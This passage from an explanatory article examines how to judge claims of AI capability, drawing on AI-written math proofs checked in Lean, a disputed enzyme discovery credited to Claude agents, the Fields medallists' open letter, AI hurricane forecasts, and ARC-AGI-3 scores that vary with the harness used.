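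Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. People still have to confirm that Lean checked the statement they meant. Huxiu points out that a checker can't show where an idea came from. People would very likely have noticed an earlier complete solution to a problem this famous, but a minor problem may already be solved in some obscure paper. Parts of a new proof may also come from other people's work. Scientific American reports that language models reuse human ideas, often without attribution.

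Companies also choose which successes to announce. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists results on ten problems that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026, including sphere packing and a question in group theory. A model that solves one open problem in a hundred would solve about ten if it tried 1,000. The low success rate would not make the proofs any worse, but it would give a mathematician with an eleventh problem little reason to expect a solution.

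Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also cautions that some solved problems may not matter much and that people may not have tried hard to solve them. Epoch has therefore built a benchmark of open problems and asked mathematicians to grade their significance. Because the list of problems is fixed in advance, failures count as well as successes.

Human guidance can also make a result hard to interpret. The 3-SAT algorithm needed no guidance, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the most famous problems in mathematics, as joint work by Levent Alpöge and Claude. The proof is still new, but we would need to know what Alpöge suggested to judge what Claude could have done alone.

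### A disputed enzyme discovery

A dispute over a discovery in biology shows how hard it can be to establish where a result came from. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. By early October nobody knew what it did.

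Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic had suggested.

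Anthropic said in September that Claude wasn't trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is right, Claude can't have learned of the finding from the Copenhagen team's conversations. Mestre's suggestion about guidance could still be right, because a scientist can steer a search by choosing which databases and kinds of enzyme to look at.

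The two groups may also have found the same thing independently, since anyone searching similar DNA data could come across the same genes. In that case, the Copenhagen team would have been first, but Claude still wouldn't have been recalling an answer. Full records of the instructions and the agents' searches would help show how much people guided the agents, but they couldn't easily rule out that information about the finding had reached the training data by another route.

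### The Fields medallists' letter

Some mathematicians object to using open problems as tests of AI. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but write that AI companies' push to use such problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

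The signatories mainly argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that mass-producing answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

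They also say that companies often rush to announce solutions without properly describing the methods or earlier work, which raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. They still think AI could improve and speed up real mathematical study.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two critical replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too large for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he says universities and journals have long rewarded producing papers, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at it.

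These replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the number of solved problems measures understanding. It did so only because people had to develop new ideas to solve the problems, much as a bar exam relies on abilities that nearly every adult has. But the signatories may be too pessimistic in fearing that nobody will absorb the new ideas. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's result.

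The supply of open problems to use as test questions is also limited. Huxiu reports that Terence Tao, one of the signatories, calls good mathematical problems a "non-renewable resource". Once a solution is published, later models can train on it, so solving that problem no longer shows that a model can do more than recall.

### Forecasts of later weather

When a computer forecasts where a hurricane will be in five days, no document can already contain the answer. The forecast also goes on record before anyone knows whether it will prove accurate.

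The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead about as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the center's official ones up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better than the center did, by up to 30 percent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

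This is very good evidence that the model isn't repeating stored answers, and it comes from work that people depend on. But it covers only part of one season, which has a limited number of storms. A model could also do well by learning patterns from past storms, which takes more than rote recall but might fail in a storm unlike any on record. And success with hurricanes is almost no evidence about whether a language model can reason about law.

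### Games without instructions

In all these tests, a model could use methods it had learned in training. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to see whether a system can work out something unfamiliar during the test. In the first two versions, the system has to solve visual puzzles it hasn't seen before. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses simple games with no stated rules or goal.

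Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. The player has to find out by trial what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need the first time they play. A score of 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

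ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter, an alternative described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

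| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

When the test came out in March, the best verified score was 0.51 percent. ARC Prize lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 percent.

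Even with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 5 had in July, so the headline of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. But a harness can make an enormous difference. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. With this harness, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games, up from 13 percent without it. People supplied that method, so the higher score reflects their ideas as well as the model's abilities.

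Developers can also prepare models for new puzzles by training them on old ones. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's own analysis, reports signs that models had trained on ARC puzzles, as they used the puzzles' colour code correctly without being told what it was. In the 2026 competition, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A system can evidently solve a fair share of these puzzles without the broad knowledge of a large language model.

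In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but says the key question is how robust that ability is. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether he is right, because each game has fixed rules and shows clearly whether the player has completed a level.

The test also doesn't show learning in the sense of a lasting change, because playing a game doesn't alter the model itself. Information from the game stays in the model's notes and saved reasoning, and if nobody keeps those, the model has to start again the next time. To test for lasting learning, researchers would have to give the model a related game weeks later, with whatever memory it normally has, and see whether it needs fewer actions than a copy that never played the first game.
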